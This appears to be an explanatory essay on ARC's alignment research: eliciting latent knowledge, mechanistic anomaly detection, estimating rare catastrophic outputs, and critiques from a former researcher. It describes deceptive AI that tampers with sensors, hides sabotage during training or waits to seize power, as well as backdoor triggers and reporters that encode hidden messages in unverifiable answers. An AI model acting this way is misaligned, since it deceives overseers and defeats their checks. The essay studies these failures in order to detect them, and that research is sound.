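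The method has to pick out one point in a chain of causes, after the cure or the defence but before the camera. ARC proposed using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If nobody comes to steal the diamond, or if the AI stops the robber, the diamond is safe, and this makes both sensors look right. A robber who tampers has to fool each sensor, and the diamond's safety doesn't affect the readings. The method therefore looks for the latest cause that the two readings share. On a new plan, it looks for an explanation that accounts for each reading separately but leaves their agreement unexplained. Such an explanation should exist if a robber has tampered with both sensors, but not if the diamond is safe, because the diamond then accounts for both readings.

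This brings back part of the problem that the new question had dropped, because distinguishing "the diamond is safe" from everything that usually leads up to it is close to finding the human concept in the model. Christiano mostly put the two-sensor idea on hold until ARC had a precise notion of explanation, since without one nobody can tell whether the idea works.

### Why finding an explanation might be feasible

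In late 2022 ARC spent about a third of its research time on defining explanations and another third on checking whether an explanation covers a particular case. Its candidate definition was the heuristic argument, a reasoned estimate that assumes quantities are unrelated unless somebody gives a reason to think otherwise. The remaining task, finding explanations, looked hardest, and ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* called it the natural candidate for the plan's main technical risk because there was no simple intuitive story for why it should be possible.

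ARC is optimistic about finding explanations because once researchers have a formal definition and a program that checks explanations against it, they can score any candidate and search for a good one. The simplest hope is that explanations are no bigger than the models they explain. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, has 175 billion parameters. If an explanation of why it tends to use "happy" and "smile" together also fits into 175 billion parameters, exhaustive search would find the explanation at least as fast as it found the model. Real training instead improves a model in many small steps, so ARC would need each small change in the model to require an equally small change in the explanation.

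The Game of Life is a counterexample to the simple version, because its rules take perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining some correlation might require describing a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC argues that such a pattern matters only if the model's grid is big enough for the pattern to appear by chance fairly often. A search that uses as much computation as the model uses on its random cells should then find the pattern too. ARC therefore conjectured that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. It considered this plausible and knew of no clear counterexample, but had no proof.

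ARC also considered the objection that it had hidden the whole difficulty of alignment inside "finding explanations". Its main reply was that people usually think alignment is hard because nobody can define what they want, so reaching a well-posed problem removes some of the difficulty, even if the search turns out to be infeasible. This is a good argument for the value of a definition, but a well-posed search can still be hopeless, such as finding the key to a strong cipher. The argument also applies only once ARC has the definition, and in 2022 it was still working on one.

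### Numbers that only look prime

Even a perfect explanation of normal behaviour doesn't help if nobody can tell which mechanism is at work in a given case. The best hard case in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* uses the Fermat test, which checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a at random, raising it to the power n and dividing by n. If the remainder is a, the number passes. For n = 7 and a = 2, the power is 128, which leaves a remainder of 2, so 7 passes. For n = 9 and a = 2, the power is 512, which leaves 8, so 9 is not prime.

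Every prime passes the test for every a, but so do some numbers that are not prime, called Carmichael numbers. One is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because subtracting 1 from each of these factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all happen to divide 560. Carmichael numbers therefore pass because of a set of coincidences, rather than for the simple reason that primes do.

Suppose people knew only the Fermat test, took it as their definition of "prime", and asked an AI for a large prime with some further property. If the property is rare among primes but common among other numbers, the AI may return a Carmichael number. In the analogy, passing the test stands for a camera that shows smiling people, primes stand for people who are really happy, and Carmichael numbers stand for a camera that somebody has tampered with.

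Mathematicians can tell the two apart. The Rabin-Miller test looks at square roots of 1, meaning numbers whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. If n is prime, the only ones are 1 and n − 1. For n = 561, the test finds 67, whose square is 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 cannot be prime. ARC therefore had no example of two clearly different mechanisms that nobody could efficiently distinguish. But people knew the Fermat test for many years before they found the stronger tests, and ARC saw no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to the stronger ones automatically. A training process might likewise learn to predict smiling faces without learning to tell real ones from fakes.

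ARC put the chance at about 20% that some exact version of "all distinct mechanisms can be distinguished" is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering. It still called this its "plan A", partly because the consequences would be so bad if the claim were false. If no efficient method can recognise tampering, no reporter can learn to recognise it, even from perfect labels, and no amount of interpretability will reveal it. In a sense the AI itself would not know whether it was tampering. ARC's fallback ideas were to make fooling the sensors harder than doing the task, to make the sensors so robust that only a deliberate plan could fool them, or to define "knowing" and check that the AI knows what is going on. The new question had led ARC to an assumption that its earlier work took for granted and that it now thought was probably false in full generality.

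### Testing a detector

Christiano thought that experiments on anomaly detection would be more useful than a direct attack on ELK. Existing models do not yet pose hard cases of ELK, but they produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. He described three kinds of test for other groups to run.

- **Backdoors.** A developer trains a network to do a task normally, and also to output large numbers on a secret set of inputs. The detector sees only normal inputs at first, and then has to recognise when a secret input is responsible for a large output. To make the test harder, the detector's designers can commit to their method before an attacker chooses the backdoor.
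- **Natural differences.** A character in a language model's story may answer a question wrongly because the model does not know the answer, or because the model thinks that the character doesn't know it. Given many examples of one cause, the detector has to notice the other.
- **Small versions of the vault.** In one, a robber wakes up after 200 steps in a grid of walls and rocks and tries to push a diamond off the edge. Two cameras report colours and a plate reports weight. The detector has to tell a diamond that stayed put from a diamond-coloured rock in front of a camera.

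Christiano expected a classifier trained on labelled examples to solve the small vaults easily, because nothing in them makes a human simulator easier to learn than an honest reporter. The small vaults would be informative only if the detector succeeded by checking explanations. Success with backdoors would show that a detector can distinguish two mechanisms when someone has deliberately planted one, which is less than the vault requires.

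*Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection*, by another group of researchers working on the method, proposes further experiments. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan by someone looking for collaborators in Boston, proposes mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also published a theoretical paper on a formal definition of backdoors. ARC is still not persuaded that the method works, and one of its researchers wrote in 2026 that nobody had provided serious evidence for it.

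### Objections from a former ARC researcher

The most detailed criticism came from David Matolcsi, who worked on ARC's theory from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of the plan. He explained his doubts in a sequence of posts that begins with *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). ARC recommended the posts to readers who wanted to understand the objections.

ARC had often worked on an easier case to avoid arguing about what counts as an anomaly. Developers have a slow model that they trust and train a fast one to give the same answers. An anomaly is then any case where the fast model's answer differs from the one the slow model would give, and the detector has to identify these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi thought even this was infeasible in the worst case. The fast model might be a strong chess program and the slow one a search through every possible continuation.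 They often choose the same move, but he could not imagine matching the parts of a neural network to the parts of that search, or using such a match to detect when the program plays badly on purpose.

On the general problem, Matolcsi returned to cases where the AI protects the diamond in an unusual way. Suppose a robber sends a swarm of tiny robots to carry off the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm and shoots them down. He found it hard to believe that any definition would treat this as the usual reason the diamond is safe and still treat tampering as unusual. His former colleagues agreed that there would be false alarms, but expected them only in outlandish cases. He feared that a robber with a slightly different drill would be enough to cause one. He doubted that the disagreement was even meaningful, since nobody had anything close to a working algorithm.

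By then ARC had a new idea for separating the cases, based on the fact that half-finished tampering looks odd. If somebody deletes half of an AI's actions and the AI was honest, the cameras may show an empty vault, but they will all show the same scene. If the AI was tampering, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi liked the idea but found problems with it. An AI that hires people to do the tampering may leave no half-finished version to find. The test may also mistake an honest AI for a tampering one. If a robber is attacking the cameras and the AI is defending them, deleting half of the defence leaves some cameras showing a false picture. ARC acknowledged the second problem but had no solution.

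Matolcsi also questioned whether the method could catch an AI that behaves well until it can seize power. Such an AI always does whatever helps it gain power in the long run, so when it finally betrays its developers, it arguably acts for its usual reason. Christiano had already answered a similar point in 2022. If the AI asked itself in every training case whether to tell the truth, and always decided to, then an explanation that took "tell the truth" as a fixed fact would account for all of its training behaviour. That explanation would not cover the first lie, so the method would flag it. This answer assumes that the AI never lied in training, but Matolcsi suspected that a deceptive AI might already have committed small, invisible acts of sabotage during training.

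Someone at ARC replied that false alarms in anomaly detection were among the objections that concerned them most. They saw anomaly detection mainly as a way to show that a theory of explanations could be useful and to refine ARC's plans, and said that it was open to revision. In 2026 a researcher who had returned to ARC answered a related worry, about a vault AI that builds another AI to do the job. They agreed that the first AI would be unsure whether the second was aligned, and said that ARC's methods would not guarantee anything about later systems. This narrows ARC's goal but leaves the case of the hired tamperers open.

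### Where the idea stood in 2026

The Alignment Research Center's 2026 account of its agenda lists five ingredients of a method for aligning powerful AI, and mechanistic anomaly detection is the only one marked optional. The researcher who wrote it, speaking for himself, thought that a working detector would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (scoring well in training in unintended ways). But nobody had stated this hope as a mathematically well-defined conjecture. He could not begin to say how detection would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either, although many of his colleagues were still optimistic. ARC had mostly postponed this work to study why models perform well. Christiano, who returned as executive director in August 2026, also expected the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. He put the chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder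 than producing it below 50%.

ARC moved from ontology identification to anomaly detection without reducing the first problem to the second in the strict sense. A complete anomaly detector would show whether a diamond looks safe for the usual reason, but nobody has a method for using it to get honest answers about things that have never happened before. Anomaly detection is also not a special case of ontology identification, because it covers any behaviour with more than one possible cause, whether or not human concepts are involved. ARC changed problems because of an intuition that honest answers are connected to the reasons behind a model's normal behaviour. Christiano did hope for a reduction, and wrote that if finding explanations turned out to be the only step that failed, ARC would have reduced ELK to "a purely algorithmic problem". That would require solving the other steps, which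 ARC has not done.

When ARC turned to detecting unusual mechanisms in 2022, it kept its worst-case standard and took on a problem that extended beyond ELK, so the change was not a retreat. ARC retreated later, when it stopped treating the detector as essential but kept working on the explanations the detector was supposed to use.

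## From explaining a network to estimating its behaviour without sampling

When ARC set the anomaly detector aside, it still needed a way to tell a good explanation of a network from a bad one. It chose to test whether an explanation lets a computer estimate what the network does on average, or how often it does something disastrous, at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs using the same amount of computation.

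### Estimates that a new reason can change

ARC wants its explanations to be heuristic arguments, an idea that Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu tried to make precise in 2022. Mathematicians already use such arguments informally when they have no proof. For example, twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but anyone can estimate how common they are near one million:

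1. About one number in 13.8 is prime there. If the primality of n had no bearing on that of n + 2, both would be prime for one n in 191.
2. But n and n + 2 are either both odd or both even. Taking this into account doubles the estimate, to one in 95.
3. For only a third of all n is neither number a multiple of 3, while independence would make it four-ninths. This lowers the estimate to one in 127.

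Larger primes such as 5 and 7 require smaller corrections, and the estimate settles at about one in 145. The same calculation over all numbers gives an infinite expected number of twin primes, which is one reason mathematicians believe there are infinitely many.

Unlike a correct proof, a heuristic argument can be sensible at every step and still change when someone points out another connection. ARC trusts heuristic arguments because of what it calls the no-coincidence principle. Under this principle, if a heuristic estimate is badly wrong, there is a structural reason that can be stated about as briefly as the surprising fact itself.

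David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who criticised its work on anomaly detection, found this principle dubious. He pointed to the Hadamard conjecture, which is that for every n divisible by four there is an n × n grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has noticed yet. He also thought that a formal language for all heuristic arguments would revolutionise mathematics. By the time he left, ARC had postponed that goal and was concentrating on neural networks.

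### Estimating what almost never happens

ARC first tested these ideas on events too rare to observe. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Ordinary testing before then would show nothing wrong. ARC hopes to define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation the model might meet at least a tiny probability, and then to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe across that distribution. Developers could train the model to lower the estimate. They would need to define catastrophe strictly enough that a model could not cause one by accident.

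Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried a miniature version on language models with one, two and four layers. The model's choice of a particular next token (a word or part of a word) stood in for a catastrophe. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as Python code or Spanish words. Wu and Hilton first ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 2¹⁶ runs (65,536). In so few runs the model almost never chooses the token, so plain sampling usually gives an estimate of zero.

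They compared two approaches. One, importance sampling, searches for inputs that make the token more likely, tries those more often, and corrects for the oversampling. If an input is 1,000 times more common in the altered mix than in the original, each success with it counts as a thousandth of a success.

The other approach uses a heuristic argument. It records the network's last internal activations on many inputs and splits each record into a part that favours the token and a remainder. It then assumes that the two parts are independent, so any input's first part can be combined with any input's remainder. Three inputs give nine combinations, and 65,536 inputs give 4.3 billion, enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion.

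Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a formula that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate ten times too low adds a penalty of about 6.7 points, and one ten times too high adds about 1.4. Importance sampling did best, followed by the method that assumed independence, which beat plain sampling. Matolcsi called this a negative result for ARC's agenda because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the importance sampling baseline, though he did not think first experiments were conclusive.

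Wu and Hilton remained interested in the approach that performed worse because of cases like a network that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Importance sampling fails there because nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but one can still estimate the output's probability by treating the function as random. They also noted that training against an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them, while training against the other kind of estimate would be a new method.

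Wu and Hilton got much the same results with a second score, based on squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Both scores are undefined for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) objected that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. They found that importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the independence method tended to overestimate. They attributed the overestimates to the method's central assumption of independence, because two quantities can be uncorrelated without being independent.

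Their own method works in stages. It keeps the activations that pass a threshold, generates new ones like them and sets a higher threshold. If a tenth pass at each stage, nine stages reach a probability of one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the independence method could do better because it tended to overestimate. These models are tiny by current standards, and the targets were single tokens, whereas a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions.

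### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted a more general goal. An outside visitor wrote in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) that ELK had made sense as philosophy but was hard to turn into experiments on existing models. ARC had since organised its work around the matching sampling principle. It still describes this work as the most promising approach to the agenda set out in its ELK report.

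The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how using a network's structure might beat sampling. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the network's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸. Estimating it by sampling outputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million.

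The principle itself asks only for a tie. Sampling a network N times and averaging gives a squared error of about

variance of the output / N

and takes N runs. The principle says that for every kind of network there is a mechanistic estimator that, given a suitable explanation of the particular network, does at least as well in about the same time. The explanation must be no longer than the network's list of weights, up to a constant factor. ARC expects that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would do much better on trained ones, since they have more structure to exploit.

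Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple estimate puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49, a difference that about 10,000 samples would reveal. One possible reason is that different parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs and so become correlated. The explanation can include this correlation. Another is that only the first ten bits matter and, by chance, about 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that those ten bits matter, and the estimator checks the 1,024 combinations.

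The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could just state the answer. ARC now asks the estimator to answer a randomly chosen question from a large family, so storing one number in the explanation doesn't help. In a further version, the computer finds the explanation during training, using no more than a constant multiple of the computation needed for training. ARC would accept a doubling of the total computation, which is looser than the "competitive" standard that allows only a little extra.

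The word "mechanistic" has no formal definition. In its 2026 account of the agenda, the Alignment Research Center explains it as a ban on assuming that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. The purpose is to avoid trusting anything that could behave well only when observed. If a network gave good answers on 100 random inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not conclude that its answers are good on average. Likewise, if two neurons were active together on 100 inputs, the estimator must not conclude that they usually are.

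### Counting prime factors

The 2026 account illustrates the rule with the question of what share of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeats. Each number gets a sign, +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, so 10 = 2 × 5 gets +1 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1. If S is the average sign, the share is (1 + S) / 2.

Suppose there is time to check 1,000 numbers, and 520 have the sign +1 and 480 have −1. The signs add up to 40, so sampling estimates S as 40 / 1,000 = 0.04. The typical error is 1 / √1,000, or about 0.03.

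A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that the signs are balanced and that knowing one doesn't help predict another, so its initial estimate is zero. The 1,000 checks determine the signs of 1,000 numbers and leave the estimate for all the others at zero. The estimator therefore divides by the full count and estimates S as 40 / 2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the signs behave as if independent, the true average of 2³⁰ signs is typically within 1 / √2³⁰, or about 0.00003, of zero. The mechanistic estimate is then about a thousand times more accurate than the sampling estimate, and sampling would need about a billion checks to match it.

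The 1,000 checks add almost nothing to the estimate's accuracy, since an estimate of zero would have been about as good. The accuracy comes from the presumption, which could be wrong. Mathematicians have proved that the signs balance in the long run, but not that they cancel as well as independent signs would. That would roughly follow from the Riemann hypothesis, which is also unproved.

If every number had the sign +1, all 1,000 checks would agree and the mechanistic estimate would still be about 0.000001 instead of 1. ARC accepts this, but claims that such a pattern would have an explanation and that the estimator would give the right answer once somebody supplied it. So the estimator's success depends on being given explanations. The estimator could pick its 1,000 numbers at random without breaking the rule, as long as nobody generalises from the sample.

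### A result for random networks

ARC's strongest result concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every unit in a layer feeds every unit in the next. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of randomly weighted networks over random inputs without running the networks.

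A network with a single neuron shows the basic idea. It adds 0.6 times one input to 0.8 times another and outputs the total if positive, or zero otherwise. If the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, so does the total, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The average output is then exactly 1 / √(2π), about 0.399. Averaging 100 random runs would typically miss this by about 0.06.

Deeper networks have no such neat formula, because the outputs of the first layer no longer follow a bell curve. Wu and colleagues track how far they depart from one. They use cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the averages and the covariances, which measure how pairs of units vary together. Third and higher cumulants describe relations among three or more units and are zero for a bell curve. The method, cumulant propagation, has four steps:

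1. Write down the cumulants of the inputs, which are known.
2. At each layer of weights, combine the cumulants by an exact rule.
3. At each activation function, the step that turns negative totals into zero, replace the function with a series of polynomials and drop the terms that are too small to matter.
4. At the end, read off the average output.

Tracking higher cumulants gives more accuracy but takes more time. Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of fixed depth and growing width n, their best version reaches a given accuracy n times faster than sampling. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and averages over random weights. It applies only when the required accuracy is at least roughly what sampling would achieve with n² inputs.

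The experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and the ReLU activation function, which sets negative inputs to zero. The estimation algorithms beat sampling at computational budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that they often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had seriously optimised them for the hardware. They also perform worse as networks get deeper, and matching sampling remains an open problem when depth grows in proportion to width.

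The advantage was greater for rare events. One reader of ARC's work had noticed that matching sampling is a weak standard for these. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, a million samples give a typical error of about 0.00000003. An uninformative guess of zero is wrong by only 0.000000001, about thirty times less, so an estimator could match sampling and still be useless. The algorithms of Wu and colleagues did better. With about as much arithmetic as N samples would take, they sometimes estimated probabilities a hundred times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

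Wu and colleagues also trained one network to imitate another by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked but did not outperform ordinary training. If it did, it might help with dangers that never appear in training samples, since the estimate can include such events.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) introduced cumulant propagation in 2022. ARC says it found the details that made the method accurate only after it made beating sampling its goal. ARC has also matched sampling on some purely mathematical problems, such as estimating how much space lies on the chosen side of many random planes at once. In 2026 it opened the random-network problem to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised a total prize pool of at least $100,000 for later rounds.

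### Trained networks and scrambled code

ARC's result is about networks with random weights, which no developer would deploy, but ARC compares it to the first step of a proof by induction. Such a proof shows that a claim holds in a starting case and that it still holds after each further step. Here the starting case is a network's random initial weights, and the further steps are the small changes made during training. ARC has completed part of the starting case and hopes to show that the result survives training.

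In a wide random network, the units' activations depart only slightly from a bell curve, and the important departures involve few units at a time. But training might produce a unit that responds only when a particular combination of twenty others is active, and an estimator that tracks relations among three or four units would miss it. The Alignment Research Center expects to need "advice", extra information about which relations to track, updated at each training step. In 2025 it reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the second set of weights trained.

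ARC could try to get advice by examining a finished network, but this may be impossible in the worst case. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble a program so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's weights could be scrambled this way, no feasible analysis would reveal what was hidden inside. But somebody who had watched the original program being written would still know how it worked. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms.

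This creates a practical problem. Matolcsi worried that an AI company might say it no longer trains models from scratch and only refines one it made in 2024, which would leave no early training to watch. He thought ARC might have to ask the company to start again, and that a refusal could make the plan unworkable.

Nobody yet knows what the advice should look like. ARC's current guess is some form of compression, such as a description of a process that would typically produce the network. A compact description can still be slow to use. For example, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed completely describes AlphaZero, an AI that taught itself board games, but running that program means repeating the whole training. Longer descriptions might take less time to use, so the advice could be a series of them. ARC admits that it does not have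 "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and says that continued failure to find one would be a serious warning sign.

### Five ingredients, one with results

The 2026 plan combines these pieces. Developers would monitor training, turn the structure they find into advice, use the advice to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. The Alignment Research Center lists five ingredients, which stand as follows:

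| Ingredient | State in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of network | Proofs and experiments for wide random networks, partial progress on one trained layer |
| Tools that find structure during training and turn it into advice | No fully understood example |
| A way to handle real-world inputs | Simple cases and a list of technical questions |
| Something to align the model to | Almost no recent work |
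| Anomaly detection (optional) | No precise conjecture |

Only the first ingredient has substantial results, mostly from untrained networks. The other ingredients, except the optional one, matter just as much to the plan.

Real-world inputs seem to conflict with the ban on generalising from samples, because no analysis of a network's weights can reveal how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. ARC's answer is to use samples to learn about the world but only mechanistic analysis to learn about the model, because training may have shaped the model, unlike the world, to fool people.

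This can even be more accurate than plain sampling. Suppose a network squares its input, and the inputs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown average whose true value is 1. Averaging the network's outputs on T inputs gives a mean squared error of about 6/T. Estimating the average input from the same T inputs, then calculating the average output with the formula for a bell curve, gives about 4/T. But the second method requires knowing that the inputs follow a bell curve, and nobody knows the distribution of what people type into a chatbot.

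### What counts as explained

Matolcsi's biggest worry about ARC's agenda was about this boundary between the model and the world. If somebody types "Barack", a language model continues with "Obama". The full reason includes much American history that isn't in the network, so ARC would have to accept the pattern as a brute fact, which he called an empirical regularity. But if ARC accepts too much this way, it might also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked to" as a brute fact, and the explanation would leave out the deception it was meant to reveal.

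ARC's idea at the time was to give the search for explanations a limited budget and a score that rewards explaining the important things first. Matolcsi thought nobody knew how to write such a score. For example, a model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning how the two are connected. If the score rewards deeper explanations, the search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory of gravity before it explains anything about deception.

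He found a similar problem with explanations that involve agents. People can explain why there is food in a shop by saying that competent employees want to fill the shelves. An explanation of why the SmartVault's diamond looks safe will need some steps like this. But "a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond" is also true of an AI that tampers with the camera. He never learned how ARC would distinguish the two cases.

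Estimating rare outputs was supposed to make the task easier by specifying what needed explaining. ARC imagined a weaker, trusted model that could judge whether an action was catastrophic, given plenty of time. Running it on every action would take too much computation, but ARC could try to explain why it would hardly ever raise an alarm about the stronger model. Matolcsi said ARC had no plan for tracing the judge's verdicts back to the relevant parts of the stronger model. He also feared that estimation error would hide very small probabilities. An estimate accurate only to one in a million cannot distinguish a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe from zero.

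He compared ARC to people building a bridge across the Atlantic. The researchers studying tiny networks were like a team laying bricks in Liverpool, while another team planned the road in New York without knowing what the bridge would look like. He put the chance that the full plan would work at about 0%, and said ARC's own researchers usually put it at 10–20%.

In 2025 someone at ARC replied that the strongest case for the research did not depend on the full plan, because a framework for heuristic arguments that worked on neural networks would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even such a framework would have to deal with empirical regularities. After discussing it with colleagues, the person from ARC agreed that no realistic use in alignment could avoid them. The one exception they had found was a case where both the inputs and the catastrophe were formally defined.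 This was not very compelling, because a realistic formal definition of the inputs would itself be an AI trained on real data, which would also need explaining.

The researcher who returned to ARC in 2026 gave a bolder answer. ARC no longer treats any fact about a purely computational system as inexplicable. In 2025 it thought it might have to accept "a queen is worth nine pawns" as a brute fact. Now it expects to be able to predict mechanistically how much a chess program's chance of beating a given opponent falls when it loses its queen, and to do this more accurately than by playing out a comparable number of games. The researcher called explaining such systems "a clean subproblem", since ARC could not blame a failure on the messiness of the real world.

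The plan also no longer depends on deciding what deserves an explanation. For a network with a trillion weights, ARC hopes for a single explanation of about the same size that helps with any typical question about the network. The estimator works out the unimportant details itself, and it gets more accurate the longer it runs. ARC still has to choose which facts about the world to treat as basic, and it would prefer the simplest ones from which the model's performance follows. For example, "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model is always nice" is about as complicated as the model, so it should not count as a basic fact.

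The researcher acknowledged that this makes the agenda look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. It also splits the problem into what a computation does and what the world is like. The first part is much easier to test than anything ARC had in 2021. It is still unknown whether the two parts can be put back together. The researcher felt confident that ARC could separate learning about the world from testing the model, but said this would still take real work. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

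### Christiano's two bets

Christiano explained his return to ARC in terms of two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, as mathematicians and physicists generally assume. Researchers can measure how often a modern language model solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they cannot predict that rate from its weights. Christiano thinks such models differ from other computations only in scale, and considers the first bet very likely to be right. The second bet, to which he gave less than even odds, is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have both found and explained surprising patterns by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent could also find explanations for the behaviour it produces.

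He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can do the researchers' work better than they can. These goals include finding explanations for trained models automatically and efficiently, applying the same methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about a model's behaviour that sampling cannot answer. He thought success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Because success is unlikely, he estimated that the next few years of ARC's work would lower that risk by only a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

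Christiano sees ARC's work as a backup. He guessed that existing alignment methods had a 20–30% chance of breaking down before AI became broadly superhuman, and that researchers would then have months or years, not decades, to find a replacement. He wanted some of the thinking done beforehand.

In 2021 he expected to know by the end of 2022 whether ARC's approach was promising. In August 2026 he thought that if ARC was going to fail, there was a significant chance it would find out within 6 to 12 months. The newer forecast concerns a much more specific question: whether ARC can estimate a trained network's behaviour from its weights as well as it can by running the network.

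## What other researchers did with the narrowed problem

A narrower problem may be useful even if solving it never helps solve the original, because it gives other people something definite to work on. ELK is a good test of this claim because ARC publicised the problem widely and paid for ideas, and other groups kept working on it after ARC had turned to explanations and estimators.

### 197 proposals and their counterexamples

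In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited anyone to propose a way of training the SmartVault's reporter. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* covers the 30 proposals, from 25 people, that arrived before 14 January. Eight of those people shared $70,000. ARC had received 197 proposals by the time the contest closed in February. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

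ARC gave a prize to any proposal that defeated all the counterexamples it had published so far, even if the proposal did not solve the problem. It then looked for a new counterexample. It sorted about 90% of the entries into families and found a counterexample for each family. Some families were penalties described earlier, such as the one on abrupt changes in a reporter's answers.

One family of proposals rewarded reporters whose answers varied with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator normally responds only to what the camera shows. But a simulator can use that state as a random seed to pick one of the many scenarios that fit the video. Its answers then vary as much as an honest reporter's without reflecting what the predictor knows.

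Another family required the answers to be useful to a second AI, which might have to guess the predictor's internal state from them, so random answers would not help it. The breaker first replied that a reporter could hide a message in its phrasing. Contestants blocked this by allowing only short, mutually consistent answers. The breaker then had the reporter encode its message in answers about things nobody could check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Builders can avoid irrelevant questions like that one, but whenever tampering is possible, many relevant details are also impossible to check.

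Some contestants wanted the predictor to hand part of its work to an AI that reasons with human concepts, hoping that the predictor would get useful help only if the reporter described the situation honestly. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that describes an imaginary room with a computer in the corner. The computer is running whatever calculation the predictor wants done, and its output strongly affects what happens next. The AI does the calculation to predict events in the room, so the predictor gets useful help from a false description.

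Compressing the predictor's state came closer to surviving. The builder keeps enough information to answer many questions but too little to reconstruct the video, hoping that a human simulator will then lack what it needs. The breaker responds with a compressor that simulates the human itself and stores only the conclusions. ARC was not sure this compressor was computationally feasible, because the simplest version has to list every possible world, and it thought the strategy did make a bad reporter's job harder.

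No family of proposals survived, although one contestant argued in the comments that his own entry had. He proposed training a model in reverse, to predict the predictor's internal state from a question and its answer, with a penalty on computation. To answer a new question, the system would pick the answer that made the actual state most likely. Someone from ARC replied that, as ARC had understood the proposal, the model could run the human's model forward and fill in everything else at random. The contestant answered that random filling would score terribly. The person from ARC then replied that he had left details open, such as how to define the penalty, and that different choices could lead to totally different behaviour.

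The contest drew many people, but ARC got few new ideas from it. ARC found some new tricks and counterexamples among the entries, but said that most entries explored approaches it had already considered, and that it had underestimated how much they would converge. This suggests that ARC had stated the problem clearly enough for strangers to reach the same ideas within weeks, and that few new ideas remained that people could reach quickly. One contestant later wrote that most of the value for them had been in seeing the builder-breaker method at work.

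Mark Xu of ARC said in the comments that the problem did not seem to have a "simple trick" solution, but that ARC had not hit a core obstruction either. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at perhaps one in three.

### When two minds must share a concept

John Wentworth, who had criticised the way ARC chose its problems, worked on the mismatch between concepts from a different direction. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) began with a puzzle that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous: two models can make exactly the same predictions with completely different internal workings. Yet in practice, concepts seem to converge. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of what it might refer to. Wentworth and Lorell asked when an agent can be sure that its concepts are translatable into another agent's.

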